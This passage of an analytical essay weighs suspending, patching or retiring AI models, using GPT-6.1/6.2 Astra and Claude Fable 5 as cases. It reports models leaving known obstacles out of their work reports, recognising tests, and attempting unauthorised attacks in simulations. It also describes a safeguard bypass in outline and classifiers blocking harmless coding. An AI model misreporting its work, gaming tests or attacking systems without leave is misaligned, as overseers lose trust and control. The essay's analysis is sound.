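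The strongest reason to hold the update back was that its replacement already existed. GPT-6 Astra was in service, so users lost only the improvements that GPT-6.1 would have brought, and only for a short time. In the terms of the sum, harm before action was zero, and the net loss from waiting was

days of delay × (extra benefit of the update − extra harm of the update)

OpenAI could see without precise figures that this was likely to be small or negative. GPT-6 Astra was an imperfect fallback. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. But in OpenAI's own simulation, with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model.

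OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Users waited 17 to 47 days longer than they would have for an October launch. It is doubtful that the successor fully solved the problem. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1.

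The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. Zvi argues that similar scores on the alignment tests may even mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI has not published the failure rate it would have accepted for GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell whether it held GPT-6.2 to the same standard or a lower one.

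Since then, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has described a review that every model must pass before employees can use it, and again before its public release. Stopping a model at one of these points is much easier than withdrawing it later, because nobody outside the company depends on it yet. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was a good one on the public evidence, but it was easy compared with others of its kind. It shows that OpenAI will delay a product that fails its tests, but not whether it would withdraw one that millions of people use.

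### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 was harder on users because the model was already in use when the US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The model returned on 1 July, 18 to 19 days later.

The export controls forced the suspension, but the government didn't explain them in detail in its letter. By Anthropic's account, the trigger was the Amazon report, in which researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

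That account may be incomplete. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards doesn't obviously explain why the order also cut off access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners. Officials may have worried more about the abilities of the model that the two products share, but this is a guess.

#### How serious the bypass was

After the incident, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating the severity of bypasses. The table applies the scale's four criteria to the Amazon finding, using the facts in Anthropic's account.

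| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Fable 5 bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The bypass speeds up even experts | Low. Weaker public models found the same vulnerabilities |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low. It exposed one narrow behaviour |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | Unknown |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | Unknown |

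On the first criterion, every model that Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic ran these tests itself and designed the scale after the event, so an independent repeat of the tests would be stronger evidence. The scale is still better than asking only whether a bypass exists, because it would distinguish this case from one where a single technique enabled every kind of attack.

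#### Whether suspension was the right choice

If Anthropic's facts are correct, the suspension was clearly the wrong choice. Claude Opus 4.8, the older model users could turn to, also found the same vulnerabilities. Moving everyone to it would have prevented almost none of this harm, so the suspension's main effect was more than 18 days of lost benefit. On those facts, Anthropic should have patched Fable 5 while keeping it available.

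The answer changes if the government had evidence that the technique could unlock the model's most dangerous abilities, which Opus 4.8 lacked. The daily harm might then have been many times greater than the lost benefit, and a forced-suspension rule would also have applied. The government published no such evidence, so Anthropic's account is better supported than the government's, though only one side has given its account in detail.

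#### What allowed the model to return

Legally, Fable 5 came back because the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Several things had happened by then, and no public document establishes which mattered most.

Anthropic built the new classifier but did not change the core model, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) points out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the Center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that good, the classifier can hardly have been the only reason for the model's return.

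The company had also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. On 26 June, four days before the controls ended, officials had approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. Since Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, that approval must have depended at least partly on who would use it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce, which also suggests that negotiation mattered as well as engineering.

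The patch may have made Fable 5 much worse at coding. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a group that runs coding benchmarks, retested the model after its return. Its debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, and its score for reorganising existing code from 73.6 to 38.4. BridgeMind blamed the new safeguards for passing too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has verified these results, and one group's benchmark may contain far more tasks that trigger a security classifier than ordinary coding does. But in the invented example, losing a tenth of the model's benefit to a patch was enough to change the decision, so Anthropic should publish how often the classifier blocks harmless coding requests.

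Anthropic has also not said how long the classifier took to build, or how well it holds against altered versions of the reported technique.

### A decision sequence

The steps below assume that the developer still controls the model. They start when someone reports a harmful tendency.

1. Reproduce the failure and estimate how often it happens. Note the date, and check whether the law sets a deadline for reporting it.
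2. Ask whether one failure could do severe harm that nobody can undo. If so, and the chance of at least one case before a fix exceeds the limit set in advance, suspend the smallest part of the product that will stop it. Make an exception only if the suspension would do comparable permanent harm.
3. For any other fault, compare the harm the model does each day with the benefit users would lose each day without it. Suspend the model if the harm is larger. If it is smaller, keep the model in service and restrict the riskiest uses.
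4. Find out where the tendency lies. If a prompt or a tool causes it, change that. If the last update caused it, roll back to a checkpoint that passes the same tests. If it is older, expect a long repair.
5. Start work on the patch and the replacement at the same time, and estimate when each will be ready.
6. Pay skilled people to attack the patch. Measure the share of harm it removes, the harmless requests it refuses and the time an expert needs to get past it. Repeat the test every few weeks after release.
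7. Put the replacement through the test that exposed the original fault, then look for new faults.
8. Add up the loss from patching in service, from suspending until the patch is ready, and from retiring. Repeat the sum with the lowest and highest plausible value of each input.
9. If one option is cheapest throughout, choose it. If the cheapest option changes, prefer the one that is easiest to reverse, and measure the input that changed the answer.
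10. Retire the model if no patch passes, if patches keep failing in new ways, or if a tested replacement would do less harm overall. Keep the weights, unless their theft could cause a catastrophe.
11. Before bringing back a suspended model, publish the failure rate it had to meet and the rate it achieved. Set a date to check again.
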